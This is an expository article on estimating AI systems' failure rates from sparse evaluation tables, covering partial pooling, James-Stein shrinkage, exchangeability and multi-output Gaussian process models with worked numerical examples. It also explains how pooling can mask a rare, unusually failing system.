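# Pooling AI evaluation results with multi-output Gaussian processes, and what it does to rare-failure estimates

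## Sparse evaluation tables, Gaussian processes and shrinkage

AI developers, government institutes and academic groups evaluate AI systems by giving them tasks and recording how often they succeed or fail, in a table with a row for each system and a column for each task. Most cells are empty, and many of the others are based on only a few trials. A multi-output Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates all the rows together, using every system's results to help estimate each one. It combines partial pooling with Gaussian processes, both of which are older than modern AI. Pooling tends to make estimates more accurate when the systems resemble one another, but it also pulls each estimate towards the group, which can hide a system that fails unusually often.

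A system here means one AI model in one fixed configuration of prompt, tools and settings. Its failure rate is the probability that it fails on one trial from a stated distribution of tests. The configuration matters a good deal. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed benchmarks on which a model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its outputs into actions. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, rankings of fixed model–scaffold pairs scored 0.935 to 0.994, while rankings of the underlying models, which should hold across scaffolds, scored only 0.148 to 0.841.

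### Tables with few trials per cell

Public evaluation results are sparse. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks and found results for only 4,493 of the 59,408 cells, or 7.6%. Merging near-duplicates and dropping the emptiest rows and columns left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. Popular models on popular benchmarks account for a disproportionate share of the entries, so the gaps are not random. Agent leaderboards are also sparse. In the data that Hardy and colleagues used, CORE-Bench Hard covers 34 models and 3 scaffolds, but only 56 of the 102 possible model-scaffold pairs have results, and repeat runs of the same model, scaffold and task are rare.

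Evaluation tables are sparse partly because evaluations can be expensive to run. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) note that solving a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars. They designed *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, to work with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) distinguishes thin cells, where a system has only a few scored responses on a task, from empty cells, where it has none. For a thin cell, the analyst can start from those responses and add information from other systems' results. For an empty cell, the estimate has to come entirely from the system's results on other tasks and other systems' results on this one.

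Chance can strongly affect the observed failure rate in a cell with few trials. A system that fails on 5% of trials will pass 20 independent trials in a row more than a third of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Differences between cells therefore reflect both real differences and chance. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) analyzes this for one agent, with tasks as columns and repeated attempts as rows. The column means differ partly because some tasks are harder and partly because each column has a finite number of attempts. Any method for combining the cells has to divide the observed spread between real differences and chance.

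### No pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling

Suppose several systems have each taken a few trials of the same kind of test. With no pooling, the analyst estimates each system's failure rate from its own trials alone, which gives noisy estimates that spread too widely. With complete pooling, the analyst assumes that all systems share one failure rate and combines their trials to estimate it. This gives a stable number, but it is wrong for every system that differs from the average.

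Partial pooling estimates each system's true value from its own data and the group's data, weighting each source by how informative it is. A case study for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian statistics, presents complete pooling, no pooling and partial pooling as versions of one model, in which the systems' true values come from a population whose spread the analyst can vary. Zero spread gives complete pooling, infinite spread gives no pooling, and anything in between gives partial pooling.

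The weights follow from a short calculation. Let θ be the true value for one system, such as its true score on a benchmark, and let y be the result that the evaluators observed. Assume two normal distributions:

y given θ ~ N(θ, s²)

θ ~ N(μ, τ²)

Here s² is the sampling variance, which falls as the number of trials grows; μ is the group mean; and τ² is the between-system variance, the variance of the true values across systems. By Bayes' rule the posterior density of θ is proportional to the product of the two densities, so its logarithm is, up to a constant,

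−(y − θ)²/(2s²) − (θ − μ)²/(2τ²).

This is a quadratic in θ, so the posterior is also normal. Setting the derivative to zero gives the posterior mean, (y/s² + μ/τ²) / (1/s² + 1/τ²), which rearranges to

estimate = μ + w(y − μ), with w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

The posterior variance is ws², which is always smaller than s². Statisticians call the movement from y towards μ shrinkage.

Suppose the group mean on a benchmark is 60 points, the true scores have a standard deviation τ of 4 points, and one system scores 72 with a standard error s of 8. Then w = 16/(16 + 64) = 0.2, and the estimate is 62.4. With the same score, four times as many trials would halve the standard error, raise w to 0.5 and give an estimate of 66. Sixteen times as many would give w = 0.8 and an estimate of 69.6. The more data a system has, the closer its estimate is to its own score rather than the group mean.

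The analyst also has to estimate μ and τ². Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, derives the same weight for groups of unequal size and estimates μ as an average that weights each group by its w. *PEBS* (2026) applies the formula in this plain form to the human raters whose judgements train a language model, so a rater with few ratings is treated mostly as a typical rater.

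### Why the total error falls

If the true values come from a normal population with the stated mean and variance, shrinkage has lower expected squared error by construction. Surprisingly, a similar method works without any such population. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein considered k fixed, unknown means, each with one normal observation of variance 1. Using each observation as the estimate of its mean gives an expected total squared error of k. James and Stein instead chose an arbitrary guess μ and moved every observation towards it by a fraction (k − 2)/S of the distance, where S is the sum of the squared distances of the observations from μ. For k of three or more, the expected total squared error is then below k whatever the true means are.

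Shrinking the results towards μ helps because noise tends to push them away from it. The expected value of S is the sum of squared distances of the *true* means from μ, plus k, so the raw results as a set are too far from μ, and S shows roughly by how much. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, show that the rule is a form of partial pooling. If the true means come from a normal population, (k − 2)/S is an unbiased estimate of 1/(1 + τ²), which is 1 − w when the sampling variance is 1. The error falls most when the true means are close to μ. With eight means that all equal μ, the expected total error is 2 instead of 8, and the reduction approaches zero as the means scatter further from μ.

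Efron and Morris tested the rule on the batting averages of 18 major league players in the 1970 season. They shrank each player's average after his first 45 at-bats towards the mean of the 18, and used the result to predict his average over the rest of the season. The weight on a player's own record was only 0.209. On a scale that gives all the averages about the same sampling variance, the total squared error was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones. Shrinkage improved the estimates for 15 of the 18 players.

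Roberto Clemente was one of the other three. Efron and Morris included him because he was an unusually good hitter. He started the season at .400, the rule pulled his estimate down to .290, and he hit .346 for the remainder. The rule underestimated him by about as much as the raw average overestimated him, making an exceptional hitter look ordinary.

Stein's result concerns the sum of the errors and doesn't guarantee that any single estimate improves. Efron and Morris calculate that, with k components, the expected squared error for one of them can rise to about k/4 times that of its raw result. They also tried capping how far each estimate could move from the player's raw average. This cut the largest possible expected squared error for one player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of the raw average, and kept 80% of the reduction in total error. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient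 Estimation* (2026) sets Stein's result aside because it deals with experiments where the analyst wants a single number, which the result doesn't guarantee to improve.

Shrinkage makes estimates worse for systems far enough from the group mean, and the limit follows from the normal formula. For a system with true value θ, the expected squared error after shrinkage is w²s² (noise) plus (1 − w)²(θ − μ)² (bias). This is below s², the error without shrinkage, exactly when (θ − μ)² is less than 2τ² + s². In the benchmark example the limit is √(32 + 64), or about 9.8 points from the group mean. If the population really is normal with τ = 4, roughly one system in 70 lies outside the limit, and all the others gain. An evaluator who wants accurate scores on average should accept that trade. Total squared error is a doubtful criterion for an evaluator whose job is to find the one bad system, because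 it gives errors of the same size the same weight whether the system is dangerous or harmless.

### Exchangeability

Efron and Morris knew from earlier seasons that Clemente was exceptional, but the rule did not use that knowledge and treated the 18 players symmetrically. This symmetry is called exchangeability, the assumption that relabelling the systems would leave the joint prior distribution of their values unchanged. In symbols, p(θ₁, …, θₘ) = p(θ_π(1), …, θ_π(m)) for every permutation π of the labels.

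The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, in *La prévision* (1937), connected this symmetry to sampling. If a sequence of quantities is exchangeable and could go on without end, its joint distribution must have the form

p(θ₁, …, θₘ) = ∫ p(θ₁ | φ) × … × p(θₘ | φ) p(φ) dφ.

Read from right to left, this describes drawing φ, the features of a population such as its mean and variance, and then drawing each system's value independently from that population. Anyone who judges the labels uninformative must therefore treat the systems as draws from a common population with unknown features, even if nobody sampled them from one. As Bernardo stresses, the theorem establishes only that some population distribution and some prior exist. The normal distribution in the shrinkage formula is a further assumption.

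The theorem can fail for a finite sequence. *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach* (2023) repeats a standard counterexample in which exactly one of two binary quantities equals 1, and each is equally likely to be the one. Swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, yet no mixture of independent draws from a common distribution can produce the pair, because such mixtures never make two quantities negatively correlated. The theorem still holds approximately for a few systems out of a large potential collection. In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), Persi Diaconis and David Freedman bounded the discrepancy in probability by k(k − 1)/n for k quantities out of n. For eight systems out of an imagined 5,600, the bound is 1%.

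An exchangeable prior is compatible with any amount of variation between systems, and a large τ means little shrinkage. Critics have often misread exchangeability as a claim that the systems are alike. In *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), the statistician Andrew Gelman recalls Oscar Kempthorne's 1972 objection that an exchangeable prior for schools was unrealistic because schools differ widely, and replies that Kempthorne was wrong to equate "exchangeable" with "identical". In an earlier post, *Multilevel modeling as nonparametric statistics* (2006), Gelman points out that the separate estimates and the single pooled estimate also treat the labels symmetrically, so an analyst cannot avoid the assumption by refusing to pool.

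Exchangeability describes the analyst's state of knowledge. An evaluator who knows nothing about eight anonymous systems has no reason to expect any particular one to be worse than the others. If the evaluator then learns that a particular one skipped safety training, the systems are no longer exchangeable for that evaluator, even though the systems themselves haven't changed. Gelman's remedy is to include such facts in the model as predictors, so that exchangeability has to hold only for the variation they leave unexplained. Many facts of this kind are available for AI systems, such as which ones share a base model.

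One commenter on Gelman's post raised a harder objection, that the remedy covers only differences the analyst knows about beforehand, and an exchangeable prior leaves no room for structure that nobody suspected before seeing the data. That seems right, and the only answer in the exchange is the practical advice to treat the assumption as provisional, check it against the data, and drop it if they conflict.

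### Seven ordinary systems and system H

A small invented data set illustrates how pooling can affect rare-failure estimates. Eight systems, A to H, take trials from the same distribution of tests. Systems A to G each fail 2 of 200 trials, and system H fails 2 of 40. In a second version, H takes the same 200 trials as the others and fails 10.

| System | Failures | Trials | Observed failure rate | Logit of observed rate |
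|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to G, each | 2 | 200 | 1% | −4.60 |
| H, first version | 2 | 40 | 5% | −2.94 |
| H, second version | 10 | 200 | 5% | −2.94 |

The last column gives the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the failure rate. Working on this scale keeps every estimated rate between 0 and 1. A normal distribution on the rate itself would give some probability to negative values when the rate is near 1%.

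The eight true logits come from a population with mean logit(0.01) = −4.60 and standard deviation τ = 0.5. A real analysis would estimate both numbers, but we fix them here so that readers can check the arithmetic by hand. About 95% of systems then have true failure rates between 0.4% and 2.6%. An observed rate of 5% is 3.3 population standard deviations above the mean on the logit scale.

Both versions show H failing five times as often as the others, but the second is stronger evidence that H is worse. A system with a true failure rate of 1% would fail at least twice in 40 trials about 6% of the time, so the first version could well be bad luck. The same system would fail ten or more times in 200 trials less than 0.01% of the time. How far partial pooling moves H's estimate in each case depends on the strength of the evidence and on the choice of τ.

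### Gaussian processes

A single failure rate often describes a system too coarsely. A system may handle easy tasks almost perfectly and fail on hard ones, so its failure rate is a function of the input. Here, the input means the coordinates at which evaluators test the system, such as a task's difficulty or a prompt's embedding (a list of numbers that represents the prompt's content). The analyst then has to pool results across neighbouring inputs as well as across systems, which requires a prior over functions.

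A Gaussian process is such a prior. Rasmussen and Williams, in the chapter *Regression* of their textbook on the subject, define it as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which are jointly normal. There is one variable f(x) for each possible input x. Two functions specify the whole process: a mean function m(x), and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the prior covariance between the values at two inputs. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

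k(x, x′) = v² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)).

Here v² is the prior variance at each input. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the covariance falls with distance, and so how far one result's influence extends along the input axis.

Learning from data requires only the rule for conditioning one part of a normal distribution on another. Let X be the inputs with results, y the vector of those results, σ² their noise variance, and K the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of inputs in X. Rasmussen (2023), in *Gaussian Processes*, a set of lecture notes from Cambridge, gives the posterior at a new input x:

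mean: m(x) + k(x, X)[K + σ²I]⁻¹(y − m(X))

variance: k(x, x) − k(x, X)[K + σ²I]⁻¹k(X, x)

where I is the identity matrix.

Suppose x is the difficulty of a task and f(x) is the logit of one system's failure rate. Let the prior mean be −3 everywhere, a failure rate of 4.7%, and let v² = 1 and ℓ = 1. The evaluators have one result, a logit of −1 (27% failures) at difficulty 0, with noise variance 0.25. The matrix K + σ²I is then the single number 1.25, and the result is 2 above the prior mean. The posterior mean at x is −3 + k(x, 0) × 2/1.25, and the posterior variance is 1 − k(x, 0)²/1.25.

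| Difficulty x | k(x, 0) | Posterior mean (logit) | Posterior variance | Failure rate at that logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.40 | 0.20 | 19.8% |
| 1 | 0.61 | −2.03 | 0.71 | 11.6% |
| 3 | 0.01 | −2.98 | 1.00 | 4.8% |

The first row follows from the shrinkage formula, with the function's prior variance in place of τ², so the weight on the result is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. At difficulty 1, where there are no data, the estimate still moves almost halfway from the prior mean to the observed logit, and the variance falls by 29%. At difficulty 3, the result has almost no effect.

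Adding a second result leaves the calculation the same except that K is larger. If the evaluators also observe a logit of −2 at difficulty 2, with the same noise, K + σ²I becomes a two-by-two matrix with 1.25 on the diagonal and exp(−2) ≈ 0.135 off it. At difficulty 1, halfway between the two results, the posterior mean rises to −1.69 and the variance drops to 0.47. Because the two results are slightly correlated under the prior, together they reduce the variance by a little less than the sum of their separate reductions. The same formulas apply to results from different systems if the kernel also specifies how strongly those systems' values vary together.

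## Building the prior: a shared mean process plus a deviation for each system

A simple way to relate several systems is to write each system's function as a sum of two parts:

f_j(x) = m(x) + d_j(x), for systems j = 1, …, J.

Here f_j(x) is the logit of system j's failure rate at input x. The shared mean process m describes what all the systems have in common, such as a tendency to fail more often on longer tasks, and the deviation process d_j describes how system j departs from m. The analyst gives m a Gaussian process prior with kernel k0 and learns it from every system's results. In the formulas for a single Gaussian process, m(x) was instead a fixed function that the analyst chose. Each deviation has prior mean zero and kernel k1, and is independent of m and of the other deviations.

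*Nonparametric Bayesian Mixed-effect Model* (Wang and Khardon, 2012) uses this model for problems with many tasks and few samples per task, and cites earlier applications in geophysics, medicine and astrophysics.

### The covariance between systems

The kernel for the whole collection follows from expanding the covariance of two sums:

Cov[f_i(x), f_j(x′)] = Cov[m(x) + d_i(x), m(x′) + d_j(x′)].

The terms that pair m with a deviation vanish, because the two are independent. The covariance of m(x) with m(x′) is k0(x, x′). The covariance of d_i(x) with d_j(x′) is k1(x, x′) if i and j are the same system and zero otherwise. So

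two different systems: k0(x, x′)

one system with itself: k0(x, x′) + k1(x, x′).

To fit all the systems jointly, the analyst stacks their results in one vector, fills the matrix K with these covariances, and applies the same conditioning formulas as before.

*Multi-group Gaussian Processes* (Li, Jones et al., 2021) calls this the hierarchical Gaussian process and compares it with two simpler models. Removing k0 leaves a separate Gaussian process for each system (no pooling), while removing k1 leaves one function for all of them (complete pooling). With both kernels, the model applies partial pooling to functions rather than single numbers.

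At any input x, the correlation between any two systems is k0(x, x)/(k0(x, x) + k1(x, x)). The kernel uses the system labels only to check whether they are equal, so the prior is exchangeable. It also has the form in de Finetti's theorem, because the functions f_j are, given m, independent draws from one population, a Gaussian process with mean m and kernel k1.

Li and colleagues also show that a common correlation among J groups must lie between −1/(J − 1) and 1. Two systems can therefore have a correlation of −1, but the lower limit rises toward zero as J grows. A shared mean process produces only correlations of zero or more, as de Finetti's theorem requires.

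Equal correlation is a strong assumption because it gives two versions of one model the same prior correlation as two models from different developers. Li and colleagues call the hierarchical model restrictive for this reason and propose kernels in which the correlation depends on a distance between groups.

### One input worked by hand

In an example with a single input, each function reduces to one number. Let k0 = 1, k1 = 0.25 and the noise variance be 0.1, with every value measured from its prior mean. This k1 matches the variance of the true logits of systems A to H, which had a standard deviation of 0.5. Each system's value then has a prior variance of 1.25, and the values of any two systems have a prior correlation of 0.8.

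Suppose the evaluators observe +1 on system A and have not tested system B. The result on A has variance 1 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 1.35, and its covariance with B's value is 1. Conditioning gives

posterior mean of B = 1/1.35 ≈ 0.74

posterior variance of B = 1.25 − 1²/1.35 ≈ 0.51.

If the prior mean corresponds to a failure rate of 1% and A's observed rate is 2.7%, the estimate for B rises to 2.1% without any trials on B.

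The calculation attributes 0.74 of A's result to the shared mean, 0.19 to A's own deviation and 0.07 to noise, in proportion to their variances. Only the shared-mean part carries over to B. The split comes entirely from the prior variances, so one result cannot show whether it is right. In general, a result on A reduces the variance for B by c²/(v + s²), where c is the covariance between the systems, v is A's variance and s² is the noise variance. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) concludes that a large covariance between tasks does not by itself make sharing beneficial.

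Suppose next that the evaluators test A until they know its value exactly. The variance for B falls only to 1.25 − 1²/1.25 = 0.45, because they still cannot tell how much of A's value belongs to m. Testing other systems as well reduces this uncertainty. With n systems other than B, the posterior variance of m is 1/(1 + n/(0.25 + s²)), and the variance for B is that plus 0.25.

| Other systems tested | Variance for B, one noisy result on each | Variance for B, each value known exactly |
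|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Unlimited | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Here, one noisy result from each of seven other systems reduces the uncertainty about B more than perfect knowledge of one other system does. But testing other systems can't reduce the variance for B below k1 = 0.25, the variance of B's own deviation. One noisy result on B itself, with no data from other systems, reduces it to 0.09. If the noise variance is above about 0.31, however, a single result on B leaves more uncertainty than unlimited data on other systems.

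Once the analyst knows m, a result y on system B gives the estimate m + w(y − m) for B, where w = k1/(k1 + s²). This is the shrinkage formula with k1 as the between-system variance, so k1(x, x) sets how strongly the estimates shrink toward m at each input.

Ashton and Sollich (2012), in *Learning curves for multi-task Gaussian process regression*, derive the general limit on learning about one task from others. If two tasks have correlation ρ, unlimited data on one leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance in the other. For ρ = 0.8 and a variance of 1.25, that is 36%, or 0.45. Ashton and Sollich also study how the average error falls as data accumulate over many tasks, assuming the data come from the model. The error on every task first drops to a plateau, even though most tasks have no examples yet. It drops further only once the number of examples is proportional to the number of tasks.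 Pooling can therefore replace an evaluator's first few trials on a new system but not the later ones.

### Coregionalization models

The intrinsic coregionalization model drops the common correlation and gives every pair of systems its own covariance:

Cov[f_i(x), f_j(x′)] = Γ_ij k(x, x′).

The coregionalization matrix Γ has a row and a column for each system, and k is a single kernel over inputs. *Multi-task Gaussian Process Prediction* (Bonilla, Chai and Williams, 2007) introduced this form to machine learning with a "free-form" matrix, learned from the results without any description of the tasks. If k0 and k1 have the same shape, the shared-mean model is a special case, with k0 + k1 on the diagonal of Γ and k0 everywhere else.

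The linear model of coregionalization is more general. It builds each system's function from Q independent latent processes u_1, …, u_Q:

f_j(x) = a_j1 u_1(x) + … + a_jQ u_Q(x).

The loading a_jq sets how strongly system j depends on process q. Each process has its own kernel, so one might vary slowly with task difficulty and another quickly. When all the kernels are equal, the model reduces to the intrinsic one. The shared-mean model, with any k0 and k1, is also a special case. Its J + 1 latent processes are m, which has a loading of 1 for every system, and one deviation for each system, which has a loading of 1 for that system and 0 for the rest. The analyst fixes these loadings in advance instead of estimating them.

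Truffinet, Ammar and colleagues (2023) say in *Exact and general decoupled solutions of the Linear Model of Co-regionalization* that the vast majority of applications use the intrinsic model, and that many practitioners still fit a separate Gaussian process to each output. They attribute this partly to difficult mathematics and software, and partly to the amount of computation required. A direct implementation inverts a matrix with a row for every result on every output, and the computation grows with the cube of the matrix's size.

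### Latent coordinates for systems

A third approach gives each system an unobserved position z_j in a space of a few dimensions. The kernel multiplies the covariance over inputs by a covariance between systems that falls with the distance between their positions. Fitting the model moves systems with similar results close together, so each system's results have more influence on the estimates for the others near it.

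This also partly answers the objection that an exchangeable prior leaves no room for structure nobody suspected before seeing the data. The prior is exchangeable if the positions are independent draws from one distribution, but the posterior correlations can still differ between pairs of systems, for example if the data show that three of eight systems behave alike and the other five do not.

### Counting parameters

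These alternatives add parameters. The counts below cover kernels, loadings and positions, but not noise variances or constant means. They assume squared exponential kernels, each with a length scale, plus a variance unless the loadings or the matrix already set it. The last row includes a shared mean process.

| Model | Parameters for J systems | J = 8 | J = 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mean plus deviations | 4 | 4 | 4 |
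| Intrinsic coregionalization, free matrix | J(J + 1)/2 + 1 | 37 | 3,571 |
| Intrinsic coregionalization, matrix of rank 2 | 2J | 16 | 168 |
| Linear coregionalization, 3 latent processes | 3J + 3 | 27 | 255 |
| Latent coordinates in 2 dimensions | 2J + 5 | 21 | 173 |

The last column matches the reduced table of Zeng and Papailiopoulos. That table has roughly 2,600 filled cells, which is fewer than the number of parameters in a free matrix.

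The amount of data is only part of the problem, because some parameters need data of a particular kind. For noise-free results on all systems at the same N inputs, Bonilla and colleagues derive the best-fitting matrix in closed form:

Γ̂ = (1/N) YᵀK⁻¹Y,

where Y is the table of results, with a row for each input and a column for each system, and K holds the kernel values between inputs. This is an ordinary sample covariance between systems, after the formula has removed the correlation between neighbouring inputs. Its rank cannot exceed N. With 84 systems and 20 inputs, the estimate would imply that many weighted combinations of the systems have no variance at all. In a sparse table the estimate for a pair of systems also depends on how often evaluators tested both at the same or nearby inputs, and some pairs have hardly any overlap.

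Bonilla and colleagues chose between a full and a low-rank matrix based on the number of tasks. To predict how much sequences of code transformations would speed up 11 computer programs, they estimated all 66 entries of a full matrix. For exam scores from 139 schools, a full matrix would have had 9,730 entries, so they used ranks of 1 to 5. On the program data, sharing information across programs cut the average error by up to a factor of six for one program and increased it for one of the 11. Even the smallest training sets had 16 results for each program.

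Data also cannot uniquely determine low-rank loadings or latent positions. If two latent processes have the same kernel, rotating the loadings leaves every covariance unchanged. Likewise, only the distances between latent positions affect the likelihood. An analyst can therefore interpret which systems lie close together, but not the axes.

The shared-mean model needs much less from the data, but some of its parameters are still hard to estimate. The data contain J deviations for estimating k1 but only one realization of m for estimating k0. With a single input, the estimate of k0's variance is almost a guess. This matters little when there are many systems, because their results then determine m directly. Separating k1 from noise requires either repeated trials at an input or results at neighbouring inputs. With one result for each system at one input, the data identify only the sum k1 +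 s², but the shrinkage weight depends on their ratio.

When each system has few results, I therefore expect equal correlation to be the better starting point, even where it is somewhat wrong. A free matrix becomes reasonable when a handful of systems have all taken many of the same tests.

### Which factor should be a group and which an input

Each factor in the data, such as the model, scaffold, task or amount of training, can enter as either a group or an input. A group is only a label, and the shared-mean model treats any two groups as equally related. An input has coordinates, and the kernel treats nearby values as similar.

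Coordinates let the model interpolate, so if task difficulty is an input, it can predict failures at a difficulty that nobody tested. If each difficulty level is a separate group, the model can predict an untested level only as a new draw from the population, ignoring that level 4 lies between levels 3 and 5. But coordinates that don't track behaviour can make predictions worse. On one of the programs, Bonilla and colleagues also tried a kernel over descriptions of the programs, and with 64 or 128 results for each program it predicted worse than no sharing.

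Some attributes, such as size or release date, describe a system as a whole. The analyst can add them to the inputs of the shared mean process by writing f_j(x) = m(x, a_j) + d_j(x), where a_j is the attribute of system j. If the attribute is size, m captures the trend with size. This applies Gelman's advice on predictors to Gaussian processes.

The choice of groups also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. An evaluator who wants to know whether one system is unusually dangerous should make that system a group, because d_j then directly measures its deviation from the shared mean. An evaluator with one system and many related tasks can make each task a group and use, for example, prompt length as the input. The algebra stays the same, and the estimate for each task shrinks towards those for the other tasks.

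### When sharing vanishes

One system's results don't always affect the predictions for another, even when the prior correlates the two. Bonilla and colleagues prove that the posterior mean for each system depends only on its own results if the results are noise-free, the evaluators have tested every system at the same inputs, and one kernel k applies to all systems, as in the intrinsic model.

The proof uses the Kronecker product, written ⊗, which combines the matrix Γ over systems with the matrix K over inputs into one large covariance matrix. For a new input x with kernel values k(x, X), the vector of predictions for all systems is

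(Γ ⊗ k(x, X))(Γ ⊗ K)⁻¹y = (ΓΓ⁻¹ ⊗ k(x, X)K⁻¹)y = (I ⊗ k(x, X)K⁻¹)y.

The matrix Γ cancels. What remains applies the ordinary formula for one Gaussian process to each system separately.

Two systems, A and B, with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8 show why. We can write f_A = 0.8 f_B + e, where the remainder e has zero covariance with f_B at the same input. Because one kernel applies to everything, e has zero covariance with f_B at every other input too. Once the evaluators know B's value at an input exactly, A's result there adds information only about e, which doesn't help predict B at any input. Geostatisticians call this property autokrigeability. Bonilla and colleagues add that it still holds for a system if the others were tested only on some of the inputs that system was tested on.

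The cancellation depends on the common kernel. To see this, suppose A and B each have one noise-free result at input 1, and we want to predict B at input 2. At each input, k0 is still 1 and k1 is still 0.25.

| Covariance between inputs 1 and 2 | Weight on A's result | Weight on B's result |
|---|---|---|
| Same shape: 0.72 for k0, 0.18 for k1 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Different shapes: 0.90 for k0, 0 for k1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

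The covariance between B's values at the two inputs is 0.90 in both rows. In the second row, however, only the shared mean persists from one input to the next. If B scores +1 and A scores 0 at input 1, the prediction for B at input 2 is 0.72 under the common shape and 0.40 under the different shapes. The second prediction is lower because A's ordinary result suggests that B's high score was a local deviation.

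Real evaluations have noise and empty cells, so complete cancellation is rare. Still, a high estimated correlation does not guarantee much sharing, especially where each cell has thousands of trials. Ashton and Sollich find a related effect with noisy data. As examples accumulate, other tasks help only when the correlation is close to 1. This effect is strongest for the very smooth functions that a squared exponential kernel produces. Sharing through the hyperparameters (the variances and length scales of the kernels) remains in every case, because the cancellation holds only after the analyst has fixed them.

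### Fitting the shared mean with Magma

*MAGMA* (Leroy, Latouche and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm for the shared-mean model with normal noise. The algorithm estimates the hyperparameters and the posterior of m by expectation–maximization (EM), which alternates between inferring unobserved quantities and updating parameters.

The analyst starts with a prior mean μ for m, usually a constant, and rough values for the hyperparameters. Let K0 be the matrix of k0 values over all inputs in the data, y_j the results for system j, and Ψ_j the matrix of k1 values at that system's inputs, with the system's noise variance added to the diagonal.

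The **E step** holds the hyperparameters fixed and computes the posterior of m, which is normal with covariance V and mean m̂:

V = (K0⁻¹ + Σ_j Ψ_j⁻¹)⁻¹

m̂ = V(K0⁻¹μ + Σ_j Ψ_j⁻¹y_j).

This is a weighted average of the prior mean and the systems' results, with more weight on systems whose results are more precise. If system j has no results at some inputs, the corresponding entries of Ψ_j⁻¹ and y_j are zero, so the systems don't have to be evaluated at the same inputs. With one input and one result of +1, the formulas give V = 1/(1 + 1/0.35) ≈ 0.26 and m̂ ≈ 0.26/0.35 ≈ 0.74, the same prediction for B as before.

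The **M step** holds this posterior fixed and updates the hyperparameters. Those of k0 maximize

ln N(m̂; μ, K0) − ½ tr(VK0⁻¹),

and those of k1 and the noise maximize

Σ_j [ln N(y_j; m̂, Ψ_j) − ½ tr(V_jΨ_j⁻¹)],

where V_j is the part of V at system j's inputs and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Without the trace terms, the M step would treat the estimate of m as exact. The algorithm repeats both steps until the log-likelihood changes by less than 0.01. In the experiments this usually took fewer than five rounds when all groups shared their hyperparameters. EM can stop at a local maximum, so Leroy and colleagues start it several times.

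To predict a new system's results, the analyst uses m̂ as the prior mean and V plus the system's own Ψ as the prior covariance, then conditions on any results the system already has. For a system with no results, the prediction is the shared curve with a wide margin of uncertainty.

The algorithm also requires much less computation than inverting one large matrix. For 84 systems with results at the same 30 inputs, the stacked matrix has 2,520 rows. Magma instead inverts 85 matrices of 30 rows in each round, which takes roughly 7,000 times fewer operations.

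Leroy and colleagues tested Magma on simulated curves and on the race times of young French swimmers, with each swimmer as a group and age as the input. They gave the algorithm the first 80% of each test swimmer's results and had it predict the rest.

| Data | Method | Mean squared error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated curves | Magma | 18.7 | 93.8% |
| Simulated curves | Separate Gaussian processes | 87.5 | 74.0% |
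| Women's 100 m times | Magma | 3.8 | 95.3% |
| Women's 100 m times | Separate Gaussian processes | 25.3 | 72.7% |
| Men's 100 m times | Magma | 3.7 | 93.9% |
| Men's 100 m times | Separate Gaussian processes | 22.1 | 78.2% |

The separate processes are a weak baseline because their prior mean was zero. Far from the data, their predictions drifted towards a race time of zero seconds. Part of Magma's advantage probably comes from having any sensible mean, and a separate process centred on the average time would have been a fairer comparison. On the simulated curves, another method that also learns a common mean, but does not account for the uncertainty about it, had an error of 31.8.

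When each group had its own hyperparameters, coverage for the true mean process was only 70.8% on simulated data with a common grid, compared with 94.3% in the simulations with common hyperparameters. Leroy and colleagues attribute this to occasional numerical failures in which one group's nearly singular matrix overwhelms the others in the E step. They recommend common hyperparameters as the default and suggest cluster-specific means for data that do not fit a single mean process.

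Magma treats the fitted hyperparameters as exact. With eight systems, the data leave k1 quite uncertain, and k1 controls how far an unusual system's estimate moves towards the rest. An analyst with few systems should therefore average over plausible values of k1 instead of using only the best-fitting one.

### A test on language-model learning curves

In *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025) applied shared-mean models to language models' learning curves, which show how performance changes with training steps or data. Their largest data set has 30 curves of 11 points each, from small GPT-style models with five embedding sizes and six layer counts. They hid whole curves and predicted them from the rest, mainly to avoid the cost of training the largest models.

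They compared two Gaussian process models. In the plain nested model, each curve deviates from its group's mean, and each group mean deviates from an overall mean. Their preferred model has one shared mean process and a latent position for each group. They first grouped the neural networks by embedding size, then swapped the two factors and grouped them by number of layers. The table gives mean squared errors for the predicted loss.

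| Compute used for the training curves, as a share of the full grid | Latent positions | Plain nested model | Latent positions, swapped | Plain nested model, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 34% | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 85% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Bayesian neural networks, the other baseline, had errors above 10. They had far too little data, and Schram and colleagues report that they improved with more points on each curve. The nested model is the more informative comparison. Learning how the groups relate roughly halved the nested model's error in the original arrangement. On a smaller set of 12 curves the advantage shrank. The error was 0.08, against 0.11 for the nested model, and the mean absolute errors were equal.

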